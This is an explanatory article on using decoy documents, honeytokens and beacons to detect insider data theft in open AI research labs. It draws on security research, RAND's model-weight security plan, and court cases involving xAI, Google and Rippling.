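# Using decoys to detect insiders in research organizations with open access to data

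## Decoys, insiders and open research organizations

In computer security, a decoy is a fake file, record, credential or system that nobody needs for work and that a security team monitors for use. Ordinary access logs contain mostly legitimate activity, so an analyst looking for theft in them has to know what normal work looks like for every person on staff. A decoy avoids part of that work because nobody has a proper reason to open it, so every access is worth checking. Defenders have long used decoys against outside intruders, and in 2003 Lance Spitzner, a specialist in the technique, proposed using them against an organization's own staff.

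An insider is a person with authorized access, such as an employee or a contractor. Researchers and engineers are hard to monitor with decoys because they know the systems and, in a laboratory with open access, may browse code, datasets and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model) well beyond their own project. Decoys in such a laboratory have to distinguish theft from ordinary browsing.

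### How contact becomes an alert

An alert needs a fake item, a monitor, a rule and a person who follows up. For example, a security team might write a document titled "Pretraining data mix, final" and leave it in a shared folder. The monitor may be the folder's access log or a beacon, a hidden element in a file that reports when someone opens it. A common beacon is a tiny image hosted on the security team's server. The program that opens the document fetches the image, and the server records the time and the network address. The folder's log covers only what happens in the folder, but a beacon can still work after someone has taken the file home, provided the machine is online and the program loads remote content.

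A rule determines which contacts with a decoy trigger an alert. The simplest rule is to count every contact, but backup software, virus scanners and search indexers read every file in a folder, so the team soon has to write exceptions. It may also choose to ignore a single opening and wait until someone copies the file or touches a second decoy. An analyst then receives an account name and a time, checks what else the account did that day and whether a program acted without its owner's knowledge, and decides whether to speak to the person, to a manager or to nobody. Most of the argument about using decoys among staff is about this last step, because the earlier steps show only that an account touched a decoy.

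Teams rarely need to rely on decoys alone. Pfleeger and Stolfo (2009), in their *Guest Editors' Introduction* to a journal issue on insider threats, described a system at Columbia University that learned how each user normally searched and flagged abnormal searches. It also used strategically placed decoys that reported to a central point when someone misused them.

Decoys differ in which actions trigger an alert. The data-mix file above is a decoy document, also called a honeyfile, meaning a fake file among real ones, and the alert comes when someone opens or copies it. A decoy credential might be a false cloud access key in a configuration file. Many people may have good reasons to read that file, so the alert comes only when somebody tries the key. A database decoy might be a row for a customer who does not exist, with an alert on any query that returns it. False credentials and invented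 rows are both called honeytokens, meaning decoys that are pieces of data. A whole server can also be a decoy, such as one that looks like an archive of old checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights from some point in training) but that no real job connects to.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre sorts these tools by purpose, Emma Woollacott reports in ITPro's *The NCSC wants to know how your business is using honeypots*. Tripwires, which include honeytokens, are meant to reveal an intruder's presence. Honeypots let intruders carry on so that defenders can study their methods, and breadcrumbs are digital artifacts that lure intruders towards either. The centre wants two million tokens deployed, along with 20,000 simple decoy instances on internal networks, and it is still collecting evidence on how well they work. It also acknowledges that the word "deception" makes some people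 uncomfortable.

"Unauthorized presence" is a different thing to detect in staff than in outside intruders. An intruder commits an offence by being on the network at all, so a tripwire only has to show that somebody is there. Researchers are supposed to be there, so a decoy aimed at staff has to show that this person had no business with this particular item, which is a much stronger claim. It also assumes that malicious insiders behave differently from honest ones. Specialists use the term active indicator for a stimulus put before staff because the two groups should react to it differently, and a decoy is useful against staff only to the extent that their reactions do differ.

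### Masqueraders and malicious insiders

*Insight into Insiders and IT*, a survey by Homoliak, Toffalini and colleagues (2018), lists eleven definitions of "insider". Some require only access, and so include contractors, business partners and former employees. Others also require knowledge of how the organization has arranged its systems. The survey also summarizes a 2008 review by Salem and colleagues, which divided malicious insiders by their knowledge into masqueraders and traitors.

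A masquerader uses another person's account and does not know that person's files. Someone who has stolen a password or sat down at an unlocked laptop has to search by guesswork, opening whatever looks promising, so they are likely to come across a decoy with an attractive name. A traitor, more commonly called a malicious insider, misuses their own authorized access and knows the environment. An engineer who has spent two years on a training system knows where the code is and which directories are no longer used, so they can go straight to the target and may never come near a decoy.

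Much of the published work on insider threats tests only masqueraders. Homoliak and colleagues included masquerade detection studies in their survey because the field counts them as part of the insider problem. Convenience probably explains some of this focus. An experimenter can turn a volunteer into a masquerader in a few minutes by handing over a stranger's computer, but can't quickly give a volunteer two years of familiarity with a workplace. For a research organization, a high detection rate in such a study is therefore relevant to stolen accounts, but is little evidence that the method would detect an engineer who is leaving for a competitor.

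The boundary between the two labels is not sharp. Homoliak and colleagues cite Peter Neumann's view that an outsider who breaks in and learns enough becomes indistinguishable from the insider whose account it is. They also cite Matt Bishop and colleagues, who proposed degrees of "insiderness" with respect to a particular resource. The idea of degrees fits a large laboratory well. A member of the evaluation team who goes through the chip designers' storage for the first time has a valid account and a staff badge, but knows that storage about as well as a masquerader would. Decoys could sometimes detect that person, even if they could not detect the chip designers themselves.

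The taxonomies in the survey class whistle-blowers as "malicious" insiders because they break a duty of confidentiality, although many act out of loyalty to the public. Homoliak and colleagues use the label for classification and take no position on the ethics.

Pfleeger and Stolfo cited the National Computer Security Survey, a carefully sampled survey of 7,818 American businesses, in which insiders accounted for 40 percent of all reported incidents and 84 percent of intellectual property thefts. Those figures are old, and they warned that credible data are scarce because organizations hide their incidents. The survey also doesn't measure the base rate, the share of the monitored group that is malicious, which is the figure that matters for a decoy. The base rate can be tiny even if insiders commit nearly every theft.

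Suppose a laboratory of 2,000 people employs one thief, a base rate of one in 2,000. In a year, ten people touch a decoy, including the thief. The other nine make honest touches, meaning they contact the decoy without harmful intent, through curiosity, routine work or software acting for them. If each contact raises an alert, the security team gets nine false alarms. The decoy's predictive value, the share of flagged people who are malicious, is one in ten.

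### Why open research is a hard case

A bank clerk is close to the ideal subject for a decoy. The clerk needs only a fixed set of records, those of customers at the counter or in the day's queue, and the bank can match each record the clerk opens to a transaction. Because an invented customer never visits the bank, a clerk who opens that customer's record has little excuse other than a typing error.

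Before starting a project, researchers read what other teams have tried, often by searching the whole file store for a keyword. They load a colleague's checkpoint from last year to compare it with a new one, or look for a dataset whose owner has left. Much of this is good research practice. Decoys depend on nobody needing to open them, which is hard to guarantee when researchers work this way. Someone collecting every document on pretraining data needs a file called "Pretraining data mix, final", or reasonably believes they do.

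Pfleeger and Stolfo distinguished an organization's stated policy from the policy it practises, as when employers forbid personal use of office computers but tolerate it. Similarly, an open laboratory may have folders that formally belong to one team but that everyone reads. Alerts based on the stated policy would flag a habit that the organization has allowed for years. To base them on practice instead, somebody would have to find out what the practice is in each team.

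Researchers also know how things are named. Real checkpoints come from training runs that leave logs, charts and complaints in chat channels, and the people nearby remember them. A fake checkpoint from a run that nobody launched may look wrong at a glance to the staff who could do the most damage with a real one. The security team can add invented logs and a plausible run name, but an honest researcher is then more likely to find the fake and try to use it. A script that evaluates every checkpoint in a directory will also load the fake, and a coding assistant that searches files for a user may do the same.

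There is little public evidence on how much access laboratory staff have. One of the few concrete statements comes from a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its *Complaint* (2025) describes a researcher with "access to and responsibility for components across the entirety of xAI's technology stack". He was one of the company's first 20 or so engineers, and xAI also calls his access "restricted and controlled", so the description may not fit a typical employee at a larger developer.

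### Two recent cases

That researcher is Xuechen Li, who helped develop and train xAI's model, Grok. The company sued him in federal court in California on 28 August 2025. It alleges that on 25 July he copied confidential files from his company laptop to his own storage, after renaming and compressing them, and that he deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. On 1 August, his last day, he signed a statement that he had returned everything. xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August, 17 days after it happened and ten days after he left, through a routine review of logs from software that detects data leaving the company.

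Judge Rita Lin granted xAI a temporary restraining order on 2 September. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to surrender his devices and accounts for examination, and barred him from any role in generative AI at a competitor until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its files. Lin found the evidence sufficient for a temporary order, which requires much less proof than a verdict. Li's lawyer had raised the risk of self-incrimination at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025), and Lin left that issue for later argument.

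xAI says that Li admitted the taking in a handwritten statement, with his lawyer present. He has since denied wrongdoing, as CNA's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* records. The suit in that headline was a separate one, which Lin dismissed for good on 15 June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to disclose anything. OpenAI says that he never worked there. The civil case against Li and an FBI investigation were both still open that month, according to heise online's *AI secrets*.

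The other case led to a prison sentence. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and had access to confidential information about the data centres where it trains large AI models. According to the charges, as summarized in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded Google files to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, then downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he left the company. A 2025 indictment put the number of files at more than 1,000, while prosecutors at trial spoke of more than 500, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

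Ding's intent remained open to dispute even after a jury accepted that he took the files. The jury convicted him on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts. He wrote that the evidence could not show beyond reasonable doubt that Ding knew or intended, during the months in question, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The theft counts stand. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to 12 months less one day, and Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

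Li and Ding both held valid accounts, and the material concerned systems close to their own work. Neither case looks much like a masquerader's search through unfamiliar folders. If xAI's account is right, the files Li took were already on his laptop, so he would not have triggered a decoy on a company server that day. A beacon inside the copied files might have sent an alert later, when he opened them elsewhere. Ding's uploads continued for more than eleven months, which would have left more chances to detect him with a decoy, but only if he had looked beyond the material he already knew.

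Some thefts would bypass decoy files. In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data (AP, *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room*, 2026). His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026).

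Supporters of hidden decoys, which are used without telling staff, see an inexpensive alarm for a kind of theft that other tools detect late. Sceptics would rather reduce the number of people who can reach the valuable files, in line with a report on securing model weights by the research organization RAND. According to Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, that report's recommendations are still only partly in place. Do decoys catch insiders who know the environment, and how often do honest staff set them off? What does an alert prove about the person who triggered it? How do decoys affect trust among colleagues, and should an employer switch to announced decoys, where staff know that decoys are in use?

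## The case for hidden decoys as tripwires

A researcher who copies a dataset to sell it may use the same account, permissions and commands as a colleague who copies it to train a model. Access rules cannot separate the two, because both comply with them. Written policies are little better. Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues observe in *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents* that these policies are often incomplete and that staff sometimes ignore them on purpose to get business done.

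Security teams can instead use software that learns each person's normal behaviour and flags departures from it. In *Monitoring Technologies for Mitigating Insider Threats*, Bowen, Ben Salem and colleagues (2009) explain that this tends to disappoint because behaviour is only a rough guide to intent. Administrators therefore tune the software to raise fewer alerts, which lets some theft through and still leaves alerts too doubtful to act on with confidence. The problem is probably worse with research staff, because changing projects also changes many of the habits the software has learned.

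A decoy avoids both difficulties if nobody's normal work involves touching it. In *Implementing Honeytokens, Honeynets, and Honeytraps With Zero Budget*, the security practitioner Miessler (2016) recommends placing decoys where no legitimate work goes, so that defenders can be fairly sure any access is malicious. He thinks the method works especially well where security is immature, such as at a company with 10,000 servers that should be collecting and monitoring detailed logs. A laboratory that has grown quickly may be in that position, and a few decoys would cost it much less than a full logging system.

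### Spitzner's argument

In his 2003 conference essay *Honeypots*, Spitzner applied the idea to the advanced insider, a trusted person who knows the organization. He wrote that such people want information, not systems. That affects the choice of decoy. A fake server can catch an intruder who scans the network to learn what is on it, but an engineer who knows the network has no reason to scan it.

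Spitzner made the case for honeytokens in an article that Symantec published in 2003. The defender can put fakes among the files and records that only insiders can reach. His main example is a hospital database with hundreds of authorized users and perhaps millions of records. Keeping track of who may see which record is complicated and produces many false alarms. Spitzner would instead add a record for an invented patient called John F. Kennedy. An employee looking for interesting patients would notice it, and since nobody is treating him, anyone who opens the record has probably broken the privacy rules. Spitzner writes that the method needs "no fancy algorithms, no signatures to update, no rules to configure".

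The hospital example, like that of the bank clerk, depends on staff having a specific reason to open each record. Spitzner's next example better fits an insider who knows the environment. A university adds invented social security numbers to its student database, and a thief who copies the whole table takes them along with the real ones. Knowing where the table is does not help the thief, because the fakes are in the table itself. A laboratory could also add invented rows to a valuable dataset. However, researchers copy whole datasets for good reasons, so an alert on copying would be useless. The alert would have to come when the rows left the network. Spitzner gives a rule that searches network traffic for a particular fake card number, but such a rule fails when the traffic is encrypted.

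A honeytoken can also lead a person to a decoy system that they would not otherwise have visited. Spitzner's example is a false email in the chief financial officer's mailbox, apparently from the help desk, with a login for a financial server that is really a honeypot. An employee who secretly reads the officer's mail and tries the login exposes themselves twice, first by connecting and then by using the password. Trying the login takes much more deliberate action than opening a file, so an honest person is much less likely to do it by accident.

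Spitzner cited an earlier use of decoys by Clifford Stoll, who planted fake files at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory to track a German hacker. Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues add that the files looked like classified documents and had alarms attached, and that the hacker was selling secrets to the KGB. Stoll's laboratory was a research organization, but the hacker was an outsider unfamiliar with it, so Stoll's success is weak evidence that decoys would catch staff.

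### The Columbia decoy-document system

Writing convincing fakes by hand takes administrators a lot of time. In 2009 researchers at Columbia University automated the work with a web service called the Decoy Document Distributor, or D3. The service fills in templates for receipts, tax forms and other common documents with realistic names, addresses and account details. Users register, download the decoys, place them among real files and receive an email if one sets off an alert.

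Each decoy can set off an alert in several ways, because a thief might avoid any single trap by disabling the beacon, cutting the network connection or sending the file out through a web browser without opening it. A monitor on the computer reports when anything accesses the decoy in the file system, for instance to copy it. Network sensors detect a marker, a unique sequence of words hidden in a part of the file that viewing programs ignore. Like Spitzner's card number, the marker is visible only in unencrypted traffic.

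The beacon in the Word decoys is the usual hidden image, and in the PDFs it is a short piece of JavaScript. Both send the server a token that identifies the decoy. Bowen and colleagues asked a random group of internet users to open both types of file. By a count of their results, the beacons reported back in 21 of 26 tests. They failed in programs including Google Docs, OpenOffice, the Mac's Preview and a Linux PDF reader, which is a serious weakness in a laboratory where many people use Macs and Linux. Model weights and source code are not Word or PDF files, so a thief who takes only those would not trigger beacons of this design.

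The last trap is the information written in the document, which works even if the thief takes the file home and opens it offline. D3 supplied logins for Gmail accounts, university accounts and an online bank that agreed to take part. For Gmail, a script signs in to each bait account and reads the list of recent visits. A visit from any address other than the script's own triggers an alert, as does a failure to sign in, which suggests that a thief has changed the password. The team was also beginning to add working card numbers with a preset balance. This trap suits research organizations best, because a false login can go into any kind of text file, including files that honest staff read.

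To test the credentials, the team built Linux machines with three invented users, filled their folders with real personal files under changed names, and added decoys such as "stolen passwords" and "credit card". They then posted working logins on web forums and chat channels to attract strangers. In the first week 20 people signed in, and almost all of them viewed decoys among their first few files. Five set off an alert through a bait account. That figure may understate detection, because an unknown share of the visitors were just curious and would never have tried a stolen password. However, all the visitors were strangers to the machine, so they resembled masqueraders. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no good way to test the system on malicious insiders and left that to future work.

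### Properties of a good decoy

The Columbia team tried to define what makes a decoy effective, and proposed a way to measure each property.

| Property | What it requires | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|
| Believable | A thief cannot tell the decoy from an authentic document | How often the thief picks the authentic document from a pair, ideally 1/2 |
| Enticing | The decoy appeals to the thief's particular interest | Whether the thief is as likely to choose it as a document they want |
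| Conspicuous | The thief comes across it easily | The number of actions needed to bring it into view |
| Detectable | Using the decoy causes an alert | The probability of an alert, ideally 1 |
| Variable | Recognizing some decoys does not help to find others | The same test on a pair, after the thief has seen earlier decoys |
| Non-interfering | Staff can still get to their real files | Whether staff succeed equally often with and without decoys |
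| Differentiable | A legitimate user can always spot the decoy | The same test on a pair, taken by the user, with a success rate of 1 |

Two of these properties, believability and differentiability, contradict each other in a shared file store. In the test for believability, a person tries to pick the authentic document from a pair containing one decoy. Bowen and colleagues call a decoy perfect when a thief's chance of picking correctly is exactly 1/2, the same as guessing. A differentiable decoy must let the legitimate user pick correctly every time. A decoy can meet both conditions only if the user knows something the thief does not. The owner of a personal laptop knows which files are decoys because they planted them, while a stranger has to guess.

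In a shared research store, the thief may belong to the same team as an honest colleague and know just as much about the files. Both then have the same success rate at telling decoys from real documents. At a rate of 1, the thief recognizes the decoy and leaves it alone, while at 1/2, the honest colleague mistakes it for a real document half the time. Rates in between produce some evasion and some confusion. The security team could tell selected staff which files are fake, but anyone it told could then steal without touching them. The Columbia definitions do not solve this problem, because they assume that the attacker and the legitimate user know different things.

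Making a decoy enticing creates a similar problem, because a topic that attracts a thief also attracts the colleagues who work on it. Bowen and colleagues accept that a more enticing or believable decoy is more likely to confuse a legitimate user. Making the decoy conspicuous adds to the problem, because everyone who runs the same search will find it. A team can put it in a folder that nobody visits, but an informed thief will not go there either.

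The beacon or marker used to detect theft can also make a decoy less believable, since real files lack it and a careful thief could check for it before opening any files. The Columbia design addresses this by making the beacon's code resemble the data around it. The decoys also have to vary, because if a hundred of them contained the same sentence, a thief could find them all with a single search.

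A decoy's believability may matter less than it seems, because a thief often has to open a document to judge whether it is real, and opening it sets off the alert. Bowen and colleagues therefore suggest in their book chapter that enticement is probably the most important property. This reasoning applies to someone who has to search inside files, but not to an engineer who can recognize a fake by its name.

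Supporters also argue that decoys make such engineers' knowledge less reliable. With a hundred decoys for every real document, a thief who has copied everything must work out which files are real, and a buyer has less reason to trust them. Bowen and colleagues compare the ideal system to encryption, where an attacker may know the method and still fail without the key. They call the design of such a system an open problem. It would also slow down open research, because colleagues would have to search through the same fakes. The chapter excludes malicious system administrators because they control the defences. At a laboratory, those administrators would include some of the engineers who run the storage and training systems.

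### Claims about false alarms

People who promote decoys commonly claim that they produce few false alarms. Spitzner writes in his article that a unique fake card number will cause "minimal, if any, false positives", but he offers no measurements. The claim is most plausible for a long number that nobody would type by chance. Spitzner also had a commercial interest in the idea. In the slides for his talk, he introduced himself as president of a company called Honeypot Technologies.

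His claim for decoy documents is weaker. He imagines an employee who tries to copy and transfer a Word file that looks like the company's research and development plans. The employee may be a thief, he writes, but may also be "a confused employee looking where they shouldn't". He advises using honeytokens together with other tools and confirming the person's intent by other means. The Columbia researchers repeat the general view that decoys rarely give false alarms apart from an occasional innocent mistake, but they also call people who break policy by mistake "undoubtedly the largest population of insiders". If that is right, innocent mistakes could account for most alerts, even if each employee rarely makes one. Experiments that measured how often honest people touch decoys are better evidence on this than either set of claims.

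### Standing decoys, marked copies and targeted bait

Most of the decoys described so far are standing decoys, which the security team leaves in place for months. Anyone with access may come across them, so the team is looking for one or two thieves among everybody on staff.

A marked copy is a real document with a small difference in each recipient's version. Staff are supposed to open it, so opening it is not suspicious, and it provides evidence only when the text turns up somewhere it should not be. Spitzner mentions discussions of map publishers who added fake towns to their maps, so that a competitor who copied a map would copy the town too. He also suggests planting a different false login in each executive's mailbox, so that the login an intruder tries shows which mailbox they read.

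A laboratory could do the same with a confidential research plan by changing one date differently in each copy. The mark would work against people who know the environment well, because it is in the material they want. But it would identify the leaked copy, not the person who leaked it, since the recipient might have shared the file with a colleague or lost control of their account. Two recipients who compared their copies would find the difference. The mark also helps only after a leak becomes visible, and a competitor could use a stolen training method for years without publishing anything.

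A security team that already suspects someone can use targeted bait. The team prepares something that only the suspect should react to and watches that person's account. An alert is stronger evidence than one from a standing decoy, because the suspect is much more likely to be a malicious insider than a random member of a staff of 2,000. The bait can also depend on knowledge that an honest person could not have.

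### The Rippling and Deel dispute

The best-known recent example involves two companies that sell payroll and human resources software. Rippling sued Deel in federal court in California on 17 March 2025, accusing it of racketeering and trade-secret theft through a paid spy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rippling Sues HR Software Rival Deel for Trade Secret Theft* (2025). The alleged spy was Keith O'Brien, a payroll manager in Dublin. Deel denies the claims.

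Rippling says it noticed him through ordinary logs from Slack, its workplace chat program. According to the complaint, as quoted in The Quota's *Tech HR company Rippling alleges competitor Deel sent mole*, he began previewing channels in November 2024 at a rate "orders of magnitude greater than he had before". He allegedly viewed channels with competitive information about Deel more than 450 times, although they had no connection with payroll. Supporters of decoys regard this kind of behavioural evidence as noisy, but here the alleged change was large enough to identify one person.

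Rippling then set its bait. It believed that Deel was most likely to call on its spy when it feared damaging press, according to the account of the complaint in The Tech Sales Newsletter's *Corporate espionage is a “growth hack”*. Rippling's general counsel therefore wrote to Deel about a Slack channel called "d-defectors", in which people were supposedly sharing embarrassing information. Rippling says that the channel was empty and had never been used, and that the letter went only to Deel's chairman, its head of US legal affairs and an outside lawyer. Rippling alleges that O'Brien searched for the channel for the first time within hours of the letter. He also searched for the name of a person who had supposedly posted there, according to FindLaw. ArcaMax calls the channel non-existent, but HR Dive reports that he both searched for it and opened it.

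Rippling concludes in its complaint that this proved "beyond any doubt" that Deel's leaders, or someone acting for them, had passed the name to the spy. If the searches happened as Rippling describes, they are strong evidence that the name reached O'Brien from the letter, since it is hard to see how an honest payroll manager would have thought of it. They do not establish which recipient passed it on or whether anyone was paid.

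Rippling obtained an Irish court order on 12 March 2025 for the seizure of his phone. According to FindLaw's account of the lawsuit, he locked himself in a bathroom with the phone two days later. He said "I'm willing to take that risk" when someone warned him that deleting data could breach the order.

In a sworn statement heard by the Irish High Court on 2 April, O'Brien said he had passed "a lot" of confidential information to Deel's chief executive, Alex Bouaziz, in return for monthly payments (*Former Irish Rippling employee says he passed information to rival firm*, The Irish Times, 2025). Deel disputes his account, alleging in a Delaware defamation suit that Rippling had pressured O'Brien into an "implausible" story and that he was really a whistleblower who had raised concerns about Rippling's own practices (Claims Journal, 2025).

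No court has yet decided who is right. In February 2026 Judge Charles Breyer allowed the racketeering and trade-secret claims to proceed. Passages of his order quoted in Rippling's *Federal Court Rejects Deel's Ploy to Evade American Justice* concern whether the company had alleged enough, a much lower standard than proof. US prosecutors had issued grand-jury subpoenas by January, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by The Currency, though Deel said it was not aware of a criminal investigation, according to PYMNTS's *Justice Department Investigates Allegations That Deel Recruited Spy at Rival Firm Rippling*. In March the Irish High Court removed three Deel executives from a related case in Dublin.

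In the latest ruling in the ongoing case, on 25 September 2026, Breyer refused to bar O'Brien's testimony. Deel had wanted it barred because O'Brien had declined to answer more than 100 of its questions and requests, partly to avoid incriminating himself. Breyer also declined to revisit his February decision and sent Deel's most serious counterclaims to private arbitration (Stan, 2026, *Deel loses bid to bar key witness in Rippling spy case*).

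A research organization could copy this technique only in similar circumstances. Rippling already had a suspect and a good guess about who was receiving the information, so it could send the bait to the suspected buyer and wait for a reaction inside its own systems. A laboratory that suspected a researcher of passing code to a known competitor could try something similar. The technique would not work against a researcher who was copying files before leaving for a job that nobody knew about, because the laboratory would not know where to send the bait.

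## The case for narrower access and trust instead of bait

A laboratory can limit what its researchers are able to copy even when it has no suspect to bait. Many sceptics of decoys would start there, because a decoy only detects a theft that has already begun. In Li's case, a decoy might have shortened the 17 days that xAI says it took to notice the copying, but a system that blocked the copying would have prevented the loss. Sceptics would also rather pay for software that recognizes how thieves gather information, and for working conditions that give staff fewer reasons to steal.

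### Limiting who can copy model weights

RAND (2024) offers a detailed plan for cutting access, though it covers only the theft of model weights, not code or training data. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies but only two specialists in insider threats. Its recommendations are informed opinion that nobody had tested as a package, and the experts disagreed about several.

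RAND's report defines five security levels by the attackers a system should withstand. The third level adds insiders, criminal syndicates and industrial spies. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a company that stops at the second level.

At level three, even authorized staff can use the weights only through an interface that makes copying them difficult. In one of RAND's designs, staff can call only functions that the security team has reviewed, such as one that runs the model on an input. The review has to be strict, because a thief could copy the whole model by repeatedly calling a function that returns one weight at a time. In another design, staff can run any code they like on a secure server that limits how much data can leave it. For the most flexible work, RAND proposes computers with no network connection, in a room where nobody may carry a storage device in or out.

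RAND also caps access at 100 people for the server with limited output, 50 for the isolated computers, and 20 for making copies of the weights. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each full copy. Two people must approve any change to sensitive code, which makes it harder for one engineer to remove the limits.

This approach appeals to people who worry about well-informed insiders because knowing about the output limit does not help anyone get around it, whereas a decoy stops working on a thief who recognizes it. RAND suggests an allowance of 1 gigabyte a month for each researcher, so one person would need 1,000 months, or more than 80 years, to remove a 1-terabyte model. RAND warns that a thief may not need all of it, since a model still works reasonably well when each weight is shortened to 4 bits, and part of a model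 may be dangerous by itself. It therefore advises planning as if the useful size were a tenth of the stored size or less. At a tenth, one person would need 100 months, and ten people working together would need ten months.

RAND recommends "effective honeypots" at level three, though it notes that their use is controversial and that many experts think they don't work. Its example is a fake copy of the weights on a badly secured server that no employee has access to. Such a decoy depends on access limits, because an engineer who opens a file of weights outside the approved interfaces looks suspicious only if nobody may do so.

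### What developers have done since

RAND published the report in 2024, when few developers had made detailed public commitments to secure model weights. In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced more than 100 security controls for its more capable systems. They included a rule that two people must authorize access to weights and a preliminary limit on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. The second measure resembles RAND's output limit, but it applies to the whole environment rather than to each researcher.

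Anthropic aimed these controls mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. In its report on the measures, it wrote that the first version "will almost certainly not be perfect". Under the scaling policy then in force, Anthropic promised protection against "basic" insider risk, which it defined as risk from people without access to the systems that process weights. The security standard did not cover insiders who had such access or could request it for a limited time. RAND's interfaces are designed to restrain those insiders, so the announcement is better evidence of progress against outsiders than against trusted engineers. Banerjee and Aarne's finding that developers had only partly adopted RAND's recommendations by 2026 supports this reading.

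### The reply on access

Supporters of decoys answer that narrow access slows research. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of authorized people fell to something like the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND argues that better interfaces reduce this trade-off, since more people can use the weights safely if nobody can copy them. But it concedes that many existing ways of working would break its rules. For example, popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, needs full access to the weights. A laboratory would have to rebuild these tools or move the work into an isolated room.

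Narrow access also leaves a group of people the laboratory must trust. In a laboratory of 2,000, limiting access to 100 people reduces the chance that a randomly chosen thief can reach the weights to one in 20, but a foreign service or competitor that wants the weights will look for someone among the 100. RAND notes that recruiters often begin by identifying vulnerable people with access. The limits on output still apply to the 100, but the 20 who can make full copies depend on one another's honesty when they approve a request.

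The more serious gap is that limiting access to weights doesn't protect anything else. RAND left out the model's architecture (its structure before training), partly because it is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer" and many more people need to know it. The same is true of much training code and many research documents. Ding's files concerned Google's data centres, so a cap on access to weights would not have stopped him. A laboratory could restrict documents by project, but researchers could then no longer read what other teams have tried. Decoys are a cheap way to watch material that stays open, which is probably the best argument for keeping some even after a laboratory has locked down its weights.

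### Watching how people search and collect

Where access stays broad, a security team can look at how people use it. In the mid-2000s the FBI arrested Leandro Aragoncillo, an intelligence analyst who had allegedly searched for material on the Philippines and printed or downloaded 101 classified documents. He was allowed to read them, but his assignments did not cover the Philippines.

Maloof and Stephens (2007) built *elicit*, a system to detect insiders who use their access to get information they don't need for their work. They recorded 284 days of traffic on a large company's internal network and reduced it to more than 91 million events, such as reading, printing or searching for a document. They combined these events with information about each person's job, projects and colleagues. The system used 76 detectors to check for activity that was unusual for that person or their peers, then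 merged the results into a daily threat score.

To test it, a separate team acted out thefts modelled on public cases, including a system administrator collecting financial reports and a disgruntled employee gathering documents before leaving. The system flagged the culprits on 16 of the 19 days they were active. It also flagged an average of 23 people a day out of 1,548. The test was easier than real life because the actors did not mix their thefts with ordinary work. Most scenarios also involved information unrelated to the employee's duties, which is a clearer sign of theft in a company with fixed roles than in a laboratory where people read widely.

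*Human Behavior, Insider Threat, and Awareness* (Caputo, Stephens and colleagues, 2009) reports a controlled experiment on whether honest and malicious people differ even when they are looking for the same thing. The researchers recruited 61 employees of MITRE, a non-profit research organization that works for the US government. They told the volunteers that the study was testing software against keystroke logging, so that the honest group would not know its real purpose. Each participant received a monitored laptop, a story about financial hardship and ten hours over seven days to research a topic. In roughly half of the stories, assigned at random, the participant was collecting inside information for a new employer, while in the rest they were working for a promotion on an important internal team.

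The malicious group ran more searches, downloaded as many documents as they could find and usually kept them whole. They delivered an average of 375 megabytes, against 69 for the honest group, who selected and organized what they found. The malicious group also split the work into more sessions and sometimes read pages through a search engine's stored copies, apparently to avoid the monitoring. Caputo and colleagues called the two styles "grab and go" and "synthesize and organize". They acknowledged that such experiments have limits. Because participants used a separate laptop, the study could not show what theft looks like when someone does it between meetings and normal tasks.

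### MITRE's 2021 experiment

MITRE later repeated the idea on a live corporate network with 150 of its employees (*Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat*, 2024). Participants had to find sensitive internal information, collect it and, for the first time in this series of studies, send it out of the network. In the benign group's scenario, this was part of their everyday job supporting a government customer. The malicious group's scenario was nearly identical, but the recipient was a competitor. A "super malicious" group had the same scenario as the malicious group but was made up of experts in cyber attack and defence, who numbered 50 according to MITRE's *Identifying and Reverse Engineering Data-Driven Cyber Risk Indicators for Malicious Evasion*.

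This is a demanding comparison because the honest group also searched for sensitive files and sent them outside. Sensors recorded activity on participants' computers and on the network for three weeks, from the week before the task to the week after it. They collected more than 10 terabytes of data on activity including file use, email, printing, web browsing and clipboard use. Participants then explained their decisions in interviews and questionnaires.

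MITRE reports finding many indicators in how people searched for and collected information, some of which worked best in combination. It also lists what did not help: anomaly detection, which flags departures from normal behaviour; data loss prevention, which looks for sensitive material leaving the organization; and frameworks designed for outside attackers. The 2007 system, by contrast, relied partly on unusual behaviour. One likely reason for the difference is that the 2021 experiment also gave honest staff an unusual task, so unusual behaviour no longer distinguished them from the thieves.

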